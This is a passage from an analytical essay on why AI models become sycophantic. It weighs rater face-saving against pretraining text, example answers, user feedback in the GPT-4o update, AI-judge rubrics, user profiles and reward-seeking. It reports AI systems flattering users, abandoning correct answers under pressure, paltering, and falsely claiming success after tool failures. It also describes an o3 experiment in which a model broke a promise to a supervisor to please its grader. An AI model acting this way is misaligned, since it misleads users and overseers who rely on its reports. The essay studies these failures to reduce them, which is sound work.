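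The researchers also used a public reward model trained on these datasets to score replies to questions about capital cities, varying the phrase that introduced the answer. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain statements and weakeners implies that raters would prefer the plain statement more than 99% of the time. Their actual choices were much less lopsided. The test replies were fragments such as "I think it's", which probably differed greatly from the answers raters had compared, so the reward model may have extrapolated badly from a small bias.

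Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar problem with numerical confidence. They attached a high confidence score to one copy of an answer and a low score to another, then used reward models to compare the two. The models consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, even when the answer was bad. In a separate test, language models that had been through preference training mostly rated their own confidence near the top of a ten-point scale, while earlier versions of the same models spread their ratings more widely.

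But Leng and colleagues also note that preference datasets generally lack answers with explicit confidence levels, so few raters can have marked an answer down for saying "Confidence: 2". The reward models must have picked up the preference indirectly, perhaps because poor answers often express doubt.

The penalty has survived in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one Zhou and colleagues had used and four that were at or near the top of a standard leaderboard. They argue that a reward model capable of answering a question should rank the possible replies like this:

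$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, unsure}) \ge r(\text{wrong, unsure}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

The unsure replies began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The questions covered general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. When only the correct answer began with this phrase, the reward models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to a wrong answer stated with doubt.

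A reward model can reasonably score a correct answer somewhat lower for needless doubt, but it shouldn't score it below a false one, as these models often did. Training on these scores would encourage an assistant to leave out its doubts whether or not it was right. Fein and colleagues did not examine the ratings used to train the five models, so we can't tell how much of the penalty came from raters and how much the reward models added.

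### Disliking doubt while liking tact

A rater can dislike "I'm not sure" and still like softened criticism, because the two affect the reader differently even when they use the same words. "It might be Nouakchott" is less useful than a plain answer to someone who asked for the capital of Mauritania, because they have to go and check, and the hedge spares nobody's feelings. "You might want to look at the courier's fee" shows the founder where his problem is without insulting him, so it can be almost as useful as blunt criticism and is more pleasant to read.

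This would explain why Cheng, Yu and colleagues found more indirect language in preferred answers, while Zhou and colleagues found more weakeners in rejected ones, although both studies included Anthropic's data. Searching for words like "maybe" does not distinguish doubt about a fact from tact towards a person.

Fein and colleagues' results suggest that reward models also treat doubt separately from agreement with users. They reduced the penalty on doubt by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal representation of an answer, with little effect on its general accuracy. The five models also agreed with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer. The same technique failed to fix this sycophancy, because removing the direction associated with it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

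Penalising doubt may harm users even if they dislike reading it. Zhou and colleagues had people play a trivia game with an AI helper, deciding after each of its answers whether to rely on it or look the answer up. For some players, the helper sounded certain about five wrong answers early in the game. The damage lasted into later rounds, when the helper's wording again matched its accuracy but these players decided correctly only 86% of the time. Players whose helper had instead sounded unsure about five correct answers recovered to 98%.

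A rater who wanted useful and civil answers would have both preferences without any defensive reasoning. A wish to save face should affect how raters judge answers that combine doubt with criticism. "I may have this wrong, but I think you lose two dollars on every cup" gives the founder room to disagree without embarrassment. A rater who wants to spare him should mind the doubt less in that sentence than in an answer about Mauritania. If she minds it equally in both, she is probably judging usefulness. To test this, researchers would need pairs of answers that vary doubt and unwelcome news independently, which the existing tests do not use.

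### Confessing to mistakes that never happened

Assistants also sometimes admit to errors they have not made, or fail to acknowledge errors they have made.

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues reported that assistants apologised for correct answers after users questioned them. The same year, Laban and colleagues found that ten models changed 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?", according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026). That figure includes corrections of wrong answers. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) separated corrections from changes for the worse. They asked four models 200 questions in mathematics and reasoning, then replied to every answer with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!"

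| Model | "Are you sure?": correct answers abandoned | "Are you sure?": wrong answers corrected | "You are wrong!": correct answers abandoned | "You are wrong!": wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 | 6 of 67 | 30 of 133 | 11 of 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 | 10 of 69 | 93 of 131 | 11 of 69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 | 7 of 31 | 14 of 169 | 11 of 31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6 of 73 | 12 of 127 | 14 of 73 | 18 of 127 |

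A false confession saves face for the user, who appears to have caught a mistake, but makes the assistant and the company behind it look worse. If assistants confess falsely to protect the user, "You are wrong!" should produce more false confessions than "Are you sure?", because a user who has made an accusation would lose more face by being mistaken than one who has only asked a question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this prediction, abandoning 71% of its correct answers after the accusation and 7% after the question. GPT-5.2 does the reverse, abandoning 23% after the accusation and 54% after the question. It may have treated the question as a hint that something was wrong. Saadat and Nemzer also didn't test how often the models changed their answers when asked again without a challenge, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency on hard problems.

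*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) added that control by replaying each conversation with and without the user's challenge and counting only the difference. It tested eleven models, first on questions about whether someone's conduct was wrong. Some challenges stated the opposite verdict, while others disputed the answer without offering one. Across ten of the models, a model's rank for switching under one kind of challenge was almost unrelated to its rank under the other (correlation −0.01). A fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of switching by 38.1 percentage points, but a mild dispute raised it by only 4.7. Claude Opus 5 hardly switched at all.

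Insults changed the models' answers less than polite disputes did. If preference training had mainly taught assistants to placate people, insults should have changed the answers more. But an insult gives less reason to think the answer was wrong, which could explain the weaker effect.

Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could check who was right. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. Only 15% of its replies showed numerical working without a challenge, but 70–91% did under four of the six civil challenges, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was much more deferential. When faced with an opposing opinion, it switched sides in 98% of its replies without visible working, and it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Someone who only counted changed answers would judge both models sycophantic.

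For short factual questions, *Not One Belief* (2026) attributes almost all of the effect to the alternative answer a user names, not to the disagreement itself. The model may be treating the user's answer as information, as a sensible person would when unsure. But challenges that named no alternative still turned correct answers wrong and did not correct wrong ones, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

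### Passing over real mistakes

When an assistant fails to mention its own error, it protects its image and the company's, and leaves the user with the consequences. Much of the recent evidence concerns agents, assistants that use tools such as search engines or booking systems.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) examined 3,600 responses from six models to tasks in which a tool had already failed. Some responses claimed success even though the failure was visible. A structured policy for reporting what had and hadn't happened was associated with far fewer false claims, and the responses remained useful. If an instruction is enough to produce honest reports, the model may have lacked guidance on what to report.

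*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) gives a more charitable account. Agents reported a failure when their input stated it, and mostly invented results when they would have had to infer it. An agent in the second situation has overlooked a mistake rather than covered one up.

Assistants can also fail to admit errors after training that involves no raters. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) studies reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome of a task. The models already had some tendency to report failed attempts, which the reward neither encouraged nor discouraged. That tendency proved unstable, so an assistant may stop admitting failure even if no one preferred silence.

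A single wish to protect face does not easily explain both errors, because raters would have to favour the user when rewarding false confessions and the company when rewarding silence. Perhaps their sympathies shift during a conversation, since only the assistant's competence is at stake until the user objects, and then the user's judgement is too. Or raters may have no loyalty to either side and just reward the answer that makes the better impression, which is a smooth one before a challenge and a humble one after it.

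### How people score an honest admission

There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how raters score honest admissions, and the closest experiments leave out the most important comparison.

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which told them something false, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, Drew, a web page or a second chatbot presented as an expert corrected the mistake. All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally well. But people who heard the correction from Drew rated Drew 5.59 out of 7 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.79 when it came from the expert and 4.76 when it came from the web page. Ratings of Drew's expertise followed the same pattern.

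This suggests that people reward an assistant for admitting a mistake, and several participants said that the admission made Drew seem honest. But every participant eventually learned of the error. A rater comparing two answers may never learn of it, and may then think that only the assistant that admits a mistake has made one. However, Sen and Lee cite earlier research in which people judged agents that corrected themselves to be more capable than agents that made no errors, so raters might still prefer the assistant that admits its mistake.

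*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) used a task more like a rater's, asking 162 people to choose between pairs of apologies from a chatbot that had shown gender bias, invented a citation or got a reservation time wrong. People generally preferred apologies that explained the error over those that were only polite or sympathetic. But they favoured sympathy when the error was a biased answer, and had no clear preference when it was an invented citation.

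In every pair, however, the fictional user had already noticed the problem and both replies admitted it. The chatbot insisted on its mistake in only one scenario, which was an attention check. The results therefore show which kind of admission people like, but not whether they would choose an admission over silence.

To find out, researchers could have an assistant tell the founder early in a conversation that he loses one dollar per cup, when he actually loses two. Raters would then compare two later answers that both use the correct figure, one without comment and one that points out the earlier mistake. A rater who prefers the silent correction might be protecting the company's image, or might find the admission distracting. If she preferred silence only when the mistake made the assistant look foolish, and not when it was trivial, distraction would be a poor explanation.

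### The polite liar

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues more broadly that assistants sound sure of things they do not know because they are trained on the judgements of raters who reward fluent, complete and courteous answers and penalise admissions of ignorance. He borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's concept of bullshit, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Lying is different because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

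In one of DeVilling's examples, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo, and the model answered with unwarranted confidence that it was 3:47 PM. When the user pointed out that the model had no access to the current time, it immediately agreed and apologised. The admission was correct this time, but the model made it only after being challenged.

The argument depends on raters preferring confidence to doubt, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Zhou and colleagues found a small bias against doubt but none in favour of emphatic certainty. DeVilling cites a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's medical answers to those of physicians. Nobody had separately assessed the accuracy of the answers, so the evaluators may have been rewarding substance rather than presentation. Anthropic's harmlessness data show that raters do not always penalise refusals either, and that this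 varies with what the company asks them to judge.

His stronger premise, that in preference training "truth carries no gradient" (an assistant gains nothing by being right), is false as a general claim. Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it was truthful. Bai and colleagues report that preference training raised their larger models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and suggest that telling workers to reward honesty helped. It is more defensible to say that raters reward truth when they can recognise it and otherwise judge by presentation.

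DeVilling is more convincing when he distinguishes an assistant's internal confidence from the way it speaks. Suppose an assistant is 70% confident in each of fifty answers and gets thirty-five right. Its confidence is calibrated, but if it introduces every answer with "The answer is", users won't know to check. Zhou and colleagues' participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that claimed certainty. So even raters who dislike boasting can train an assistant to sound surer than it is by preferring answers without qualifications.

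*Machine Bullshit* supports part of his conclusion with experiments. It reports that RLHF made assistants more prone to several kinds of disregard for truth, notably paltering, or misleading people with literally true statements. The answer that praised the coffee founder's energy and brand but said little about his costs would be an example. People also commonly palter to save face, because it lets them avoid both insulting someone and lying.

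DeVilling's account assumes only that raters like complete, courteous answers and cannot check the facts. It explains an invented time in Tokyo better than face-saving does, since a plain "I don't know" would not have embarrassed the user. The two accounts also predict different results if a company gives raters the facts. Raters who could see a clock would presumably stop rewarding the invented time, but raters who were sparing the founder's feelings would still prefer the gentle answer with the arithmetic in front of them.

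## Other sources of the same behaviour

An assistant could learn to flatter and evade even if every rater were frank. It first learns from human writing, in which people often flatter and evade each other. Developers then train it on example answers, AI judges may score its work, and once in use it may read a profile of the person it is talking to. These sources could produce some of the behaviour that would otherwise be attributed to raters.

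### Human text

Rogers and Teehankee claim that language models absorb Argyris's Model I from human text. Their evidence is a case study in which a model acts as a human resources consultant. They argue that its advice seemed professional on the surface but systematically reinforced unproductive ways of solving problems and blocked deeper, double-loop learning in the organisation. They worry that organisations relying on such models could entrench these habits because the advice seems authoritative.

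One case can show that a model can give defensive advice, but not how often models do so or where they learned it. A model that can play a consultant has normally been through preference training too, so raters may have rewarded the same smooth, professional manner. The researchers who proposed the explanation also judged the advice to be defensive, a weakness the study shares with Argyris's own cases.

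Recommending face-saving is also different from practising it. An assistant might advise a manager to hint at a subordinate's failings, yet tell the same manager plainly that his budget doesn't add up. The hypothesis about raters mainly concerns how an assistant treats its user.

If the behaviour comes from human text, a base model, which has only learned to predict text, should already give defensive advice when it continues a transcript of a manager talking to a consultant. The rater account predicts that the advice will become more defensive during preference training. Researchers could give the same case to a base model and its later versions, then have people score how defensive each reply is without knowing which version wrote it.

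However, finished assistants do not simply mirror people. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites research in which models became much worse at predicting people's opinions after alignment training, and failed to reproduce human biases in answering questions. So an assistant may start with people's defensive habits, then lose some or acquire others.

### The dispute over base models

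In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models echo a user's opinions. Each prompt gave a user's description of their background and beliefs, then a two-choice question about politics, philosophy or language-technology research. A model that ignored the user's description would match the user's view about half the time.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) report that large models already tended to match the user's views before any training on human ratings, and that the training neither strengthened nor removed this tendency. Some readers conclude that sycophancy rises more with a model's size than with training on ratings. Larger models are better at predicting text, and someone who introduces himself as a conservative will usually go on to express conservative opinions. A model could therefore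 express the user's opinions by predicting what he would say next, without any tendency to please.

Other results complicate this reading. Yao and colleagues report that rerunning one part of the test on OpenAI's base models found little or no sycophancy, and that only later, instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. Sharma and colleagues measured other kinds of sycophancy in a 52-billion-parameter model that Perez and colleagues had studied. During reinforcement learning, the model increasingly matched its feedback to the user's opinion of a piece of work, and its answers to the user's beliefs, but its tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend.

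Part of the disagreement comes from counting only changed answers. Suppose a model asked for the product of 17 and 6 favours 102 over 112 by 3 units of log-odds, or about 20 to 1. If a user's suggestion of 112 reduces that lead by 2, the model still answers 102. A second model with an initial lead of 1 would switch to 112 after the same reduction. Counting changed answers would make only the second model look sycophantic, although the suggestion influenced both equally.

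Yao and colleagues measured the effect of a claim in the prompt separately from the effect of pressure, in 13 versions of open models from five families. Every base model gave weight to the claim, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source. That looks more like using evidence than sparing anyone's feelings.

But when a model had already answered and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models mostly kept their answers, while every further-trained version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did. When the objection named an alternative, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones, so they don't seem to have weighed the objection against what they had learned.

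Text prediction therefore seems to explain deference to a claim better than it explains giving in to a bare objection. Raters could be responsible for models giving in to bare objections, but two of the models that did so had not yet had any preference training.

### Example answers

Before preference training, developers usually train a base model to imitate example answers to a wide range of requests, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage. The table shows their average results across the models.

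| Behaviour | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers under rebuttal | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Matching the user's opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Face-saving in advice and similar replies | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

The last row, which uses measures from Cheng and colleagues' research on face, is the most relevant to the hypothesis. Face-saving rose by about 31 percentage points when the models learned from example answers, but by only 0.3 points during preference training. Some of the first increase may reflect the difficulty of getting a base model to write advice, since the researchers had to prompt it differently and score only its coherent replies. Even so, preference training added little to the face-saving already present in these models.

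Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. One of the largest increases came after preference training, in a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which do not depend on a rater's approval. During that stage, OLMo 3 went from matching users' opinions 82% of the time to 94%.

To look for the source of sycophancy in the training data, Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguished sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers. They checked that pushing the activity along this direction changed the model's behaviour, then measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. In every model, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of example answers. The researchers conclude that developers' choices of data may matter more than human preferences.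 However, a high score shows only that a dataset resembles sycophancy in this respect. To show that the dataset caused the behaviour, they would have to train a model without it.

The first row of the table seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models usually keep their answers when challenged, but the two studies used different challenges. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals progressed from simple disagreement to arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues' objection gave no reasons. A base model may change its answer in response to an argument but not in response to an unsupported "are you sure?"

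Raters could still have influenced these models indirectly. OpenAI says that its example answers come from people or existing models. If developers collect examples from an assistant already trained on ratings, a new model can learn the raters' preferences before its own preference training. Conversely, AI judges often choose the preferred answers in preference datasets, so the effects of a preference stage may be weak evidence about human raters. A cleaner test would be to train two models on example answers written by the same people, who would be told to be frank in one set and tactful in the other, and then train both models on the same human ratings.

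The result may also depend on the developer. Yao and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which the tendency to give in to challenges grew mainly during preference training. A company that trains more heavily on ratings, or collects them from different people, could see a larger increase than Yang and colleagues did.

### Users' feedback and the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

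OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short notice from that week, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and the use of fresher data. The company believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

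Thumbs data therefore probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. OpenAI said its assessment was early, and it did not report training the same model without the new reward or say what the primary reward consisted of. If paid raters supplied much of the primary reward, their judgements had been restraining sycophancy, contrary to what we would expect from the hypothesis.

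Users who click thumbs up or thumbs down are also raters, but nobody has asked them to reward honesty. They may also never see a blunter alternative, as when a founder is told that his plan for a coffee business is brilliant.

If user feedback is the cause, an assistant should become more sycophantic when a company gives that feedback more weight, even if its paid raters and their instructions stay the same. The two sources could also reinforce each other, since a reward model with a slight preference for agreement would do little to counteract user feedback that favours it.

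OpenAI had some warning before the release. Its automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and sycophancy did not come up explicitly in their testing. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no specific test for it. It weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results, released the update because users had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". The first notice does not mention the testers.

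The decision may show a gap between the values OpenAI stated and those it acted on. Its published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the company acted as if users' approval settled the question. Argyris might have seen this reliance on figures as reflecting the Model I value of being rational.

The evidence for this interpretation is thin, because it is only OpenAI's own account of one decision. The testers did speak up, and OpenAI considered their concerns and disclosed them a week after the release. In a defensive routine as Argyris described it, people would have found the subject hard to raise at all. It was also reasonable for OpenAI to give weight to a trial with users when the testers could not yet say what was wrong. OpenAI may have left the testers out of its first notice to avoid embarrassment, or because it wrote the notice quickly and had not finished investigating.

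The tests for sycophancy that OpenAI then added were single-loop learning, in Argyris's terms. The company also promised to block releases over concerns about behaviour even when user trials looked good. That is closer to double-loop learning because it involves questioning whether users' approval is the right goal.

### AI judges with supportive rubrics

Companies also use AI judges to score answers, and a judge's instructions can favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took 3,602 values derived from real conversations between people and AI and selected 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge prefer sycophantic answers. A Claude Opus model then wrote a rubric for each value from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually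 wrong".

For each value, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies whose rubrics emphasised the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, compared with 36.93% for the copies whose rubrics emphasised the opposites. A copy trained with a neutral judge did so in 37.89%, so emphasising the values added about two percentage points to the neutral rate.

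The difference was small but positive for all 20 values, and it grew during training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500. It was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. However, the researchers had chosen values that would show the effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 random values, some differences were positive and others negative, so 2.95 points is not an estimate of how much ordinary rubrics contribute to sycophancy.

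The experiment shows that an assistant can learn inappropriate agreement without any human comparing its answers. The AI judge applied a definition of a good answer under which correction was unsupportive, and some human raters may do the same.

If the behaviour comes from a rubric, changing the rubric should change the assistant, whereas on Argyris's account, human raters would respond much less to the same instruction. But the two causes may be hard to separate in practice, because a company might write its rubrics after studying which answers its raters prefer.

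### What the assistant knows about the user

An assistant can become more agreeable without further training. Many assistants keep notes about their users and add them to new conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how such notes affect 14 models, using 3,298 messages from invented users. Each message contained a claim that the researchers had labelled in advance.

When a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message, the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points on average. It rose in every model, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. The increase was only 2.4 to 3.5 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

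The rater account alone does not predict this increase, because the same trained model produced the answers with and without the profile. But raters may have influenced how models use information about a user. If an assistant learns from ratings to fit its answers to people's views, a profile gives it more information to use. Text prediction could have a similar effect, as it may have in the test by Perez and colleagues. Researchers could add the same profiles to a base model and its later versions to see at which stage of training the effect appears.

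Without a profile, the models also agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. This fits with the models having learned to avoid upsetting people, though they could have learned this from raters, example answers or ordinary human conversation. The profile's effect was about seven points whether the stakes for the user were medium or high, so deliberate kindness is a poor explanation for it.

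### Pleasing the grader

A capable enough model may work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to be honest and one that aims for a good score behave alike whenever the grader rewards honesty. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader.

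One experiment used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that did not include safety training. One copy of each version was trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which said that the automated grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. A second copy of each learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the job only by breaking the promise.

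The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. What the model had learned about the grader therefore made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training.

The researchers ran experiments on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, in which they varied who disagreed with whom. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and even an invented European law. When the documents set users against leadership, the models' preference between the two changed comparatively little. These results are some evidence against the possibility that the late version was simply better at absorbing documents.

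On the rater account, an assistant may acquire a habit of agreeing because raters rewarded it. A reward-seeking assistant would flatter only while it believed that its grader liked flattery, so it should become franker without any new ratings if it came to believe that raters preferred corrections. A habit of agreeing should change much more slowly. Researchers could test this by giving one copy of an assistant documents about raters who want candour and another copy documents about raters who want comfort, then comparing their responses to the same plan.

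Both explanations could be true of the same assistant. If raters favour face-saving answers, a reward-seeking model that discovers this has a reason to give them, even on subjects no rater has judged. Its flattery would still come from the ratings, but fixing the ratings might only teach it to appear frank when it expects someone to check.

Højmark and colleagues did not test flattery, and their evidence of an increase during training comes from one run and mostly from short coding tasks. They note that a model might think about graders in situations that resemble its training tasks, but in ordinary chat rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction.

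Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* offers a looser, explicitly speculative version of the idea, in which models try to appear successful because of a mix of motives that happened to do well in training. This could explain both a false report that a task is finished and excessive praise for a business plan, since each may pass for good work. Such an assistant should be franker with users who can check its claims. A founder who knows his accounts would notice if it overlooked that his business loses money on every cup, and would think less of it. An assistant that had learned to spare people's feelings would have less reason to be franker with him than with a founder who had never done the arithmetic.

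## Changing how ratings are collected and used

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the raters' instructions, but Argyris's theory predicts that a general appeal for honesty will change little. Anthropic once changed its instructions in a way that roughly tests this prediction.

Anthropic's early harmlessness ratings had favoured evasive refusals. For the comparison tests in *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues told workers that if two responses were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objection to one that dodged the request. In earlier tests, an assistant trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had seemed far more harmless than one trained on helpfulness alone. Under the new instruction, the difference was much smaller, and the harmlessness score of the assistant trained on both fell late in its training, probably because it was becoming more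 evasive. The researchers suspect that the new instruction explains both results.

If they are right, the workers did as Anthropic asked. But the company had also switched from Upwork and Mechanical Turk workers to the data-labelling firm Surge AI, and no group rated the same responses under the old instruction. Anthropic used the new instruction only to compare finished models. The training labels still came from the earlier period, so the tests don't show whether an assistant trained on the new ratings would have been less evasive.

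The result is also a weak counterexample to Argyris. A worker can apply "prefer the less evasive answer" by looking at the page, but she has to decide for herself what "be honest" requires. The workers were also provoking the assistant on purpose, so a frank explanation was unlikely to embarrass them. A harder test would give half the raters of some mixed pairs an equally specific rule, such as "choose the answer that corrects a false claim, even if the other is kinder", and check whether they still followed it when the correction was embarrassing.

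Annotators for Community Alignment, the dataset with the weakest preference for agreement, were never told to reward honest answers, so its result isn't evidence that such an instruction works. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reproduces the instructions, which, under the heading "Honesty", ask annotators to be authentic about their own preferences. Annotators were to rely "solely" on personal opinion and ignore what the company or anyone else might value.

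The instructions told these annotators to choose personal favourites too, which weakens the suggestion by Bhattacharjee and colleagues that they thought more explicitly about values than Chatbot Arena voters did. They did, however, have to raise subjects that mattered to them. Having no reason to imagine a stranger's feelings or protect the company's image may also have helped, but Arena voters had no such reason either, and they favoured agreement.

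Other parts of the protocol could matter more. The annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, so they gained nothing by hurrying. They completed ten training tasks, some of which contained only one relevant answer to catch people who weren't reading, and the organisers removed more than 350 people who failed repeated checks. The answers were also unusual, because one model wrote most of them in batches and was instructed to represent diverse values, so they may have differed less in how far they agreed with the user. A company that copied the whole protocol might get ratings that reward flattery less without knowing which part was responsible.

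### Redesigning the comparison

A company could have one group write the requests and another compare the answers, as the untested conjecture by Shapira and colleagues about author-coupled rating suggests. Community Alignment offers a partial trial, though it was designed for another purpose. Many of its conversations open with a preset prompt, and at least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Annotators wrote every prompt after the first turn themselves, so researchers could compare the same people's choices on preset and self-written prompts. The subjects would differ, however, because Community Alignment excluded topics such as emotional health and politics from the preset prompts but invited annotators to write about religion, family and relationships. A rater who did not write the request may also not know what the coffee founder has already tried, and can still want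 to spare his feelings.

Another change is to have someone check the user's claim before raters compare the answers. A checker would tell the rater that the founder is wrong to believe volume will bring profit, and show the arithmetic. Raters who had only shared his error should then switch to the answer that corrects him, leaving only those who prefer the answer that agrees with him even after seeing the facts.

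Bhattacharjee and colleagues use this order in their automated grader, which first assesses each claim and then decides whether the answer agreed inappropriately. It matched the majority of three human labellers on 275 of 299 examples, and experts' agreed labels on about 93% of 99 others. These results show that the procedure is workable for an automated grader of sycophancy, but not that human raters would choose differently after seeing a verdict. Checking claims also takes time, and many, such as one partner's account of a quarrel, cannot be checked.

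Raters could also write down their criteria before they see the answers. A rater who has read only the founder's request might note that a good answer must address whether the plan makes money. That would make it harder for her to reject the correction because of its formatting. Community Alignment instead asked annotators for their reasons after they had chosen. One annotator preferred an answer about child development for "its measured advice", which might be the real reason or a more respectable one given in its place. Setting criteria first has weaknesses too, because a rater can still make "supportive" her top criterion, and she may not notice that the business loses money until an answer points it out.

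Repeating some items would identify ratings that carry little information. Ghafouri and colleagues have tried this with repeats already in datasets, including PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful requests were. One person gave 100 out of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Among pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

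The researchers acknowledge that full retesting would be expensive, but argue that repeating a small set of items can be informative. Repeating one item in twenty adds only about 5% to the cost of rating. It is less clear what a company should do with the results. Raters' backgrounds did not predict who would be inconsistent, so a company could not use them to screen raters in advance, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

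The method could backfire for face-saving in particular. A rater who always chooses the comfortable answer is perfectly consistent. If a company discards inconsistent raters, those who habitually spare others' feelings will make up a larger share of the raters who remain.

A company can also correct ratings it already has. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing a dataset by whether the user was right, how open the user seemed to disagreement and what the claim was about, then reweighting the parts where agreement wins too often. If the agreeing answer won 58% of mixed pairs, giving each of those wins a weight of 0.72 would give the two sides equal total weight. An even split removes the reward model's preference for agreeing with errors but does not train it to prefer corrections. The result also depends on labels that different AI graders often disagree about.

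### Training raters on their own cases

Argyris would probably have expected little from any of these changes unless raters also learned to see what they were doing. He tried to teach executives to do this through left-hand-column cases. A rater could base her case on a comparison she had found awkward. In the right-hand column, she would write the reason she gave or would give the company, perhaps "B is more constructive". In the left, she would write what she thought while reading, such as "A is right, but I'd hate to get that reply". Six or eight raters would then read each other's cases without names. For each case, they would propose a rule that would lead to the choice, quote the words that suggested it, and ask the writer whether it fitted. They would then rewrite the rejected answer to keep the correction but remove any needless harshness, and discuss whether they would now choose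 it.

The last step matters because raters could easily leave such a session believing that blunt answers are honest ones. A company would need to test them on pairs in which the user is right as well as on mixed pairs. The labels would need to come from people who did not know which raters had been trained, to avoid the weakness of Argyris's seminars, where the teacher also interpreted the results. The training may also fail, since the Harvard executives stayed evasive even after analysing their own comments.

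The cost of training per comparison depends mostly on how many comparisons each rater makes. If the writing and discussion take three hours, they would cost $84 to $270 per rater at Community Alignment's rates, not counting pay for a group leader. The median annotator there made 67 comparisons, so training would add about $1.25 to $4 to the cost of each. If the twenty or so most prolific workers on Anthropic's 2022 project made 80% of its helpfulness comparisons, they averaged about 4,700 each, and the same training would have added two to six cents per comparison.

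Piecework suits the method badly for reasons beyond the hourly cost. A rater paid by the task loses money while she talks, and loses more if reflection makes her slower afterwards. She may never have met another rater. She would also have to admit to poor judgement in front of a company that can stop sending her work, which is the sort of threat that Argyris thought makes people defensive. An hourly contract with a stable group would remove some of these obstacles, provided the people running the sessions had no say in who kept their job.

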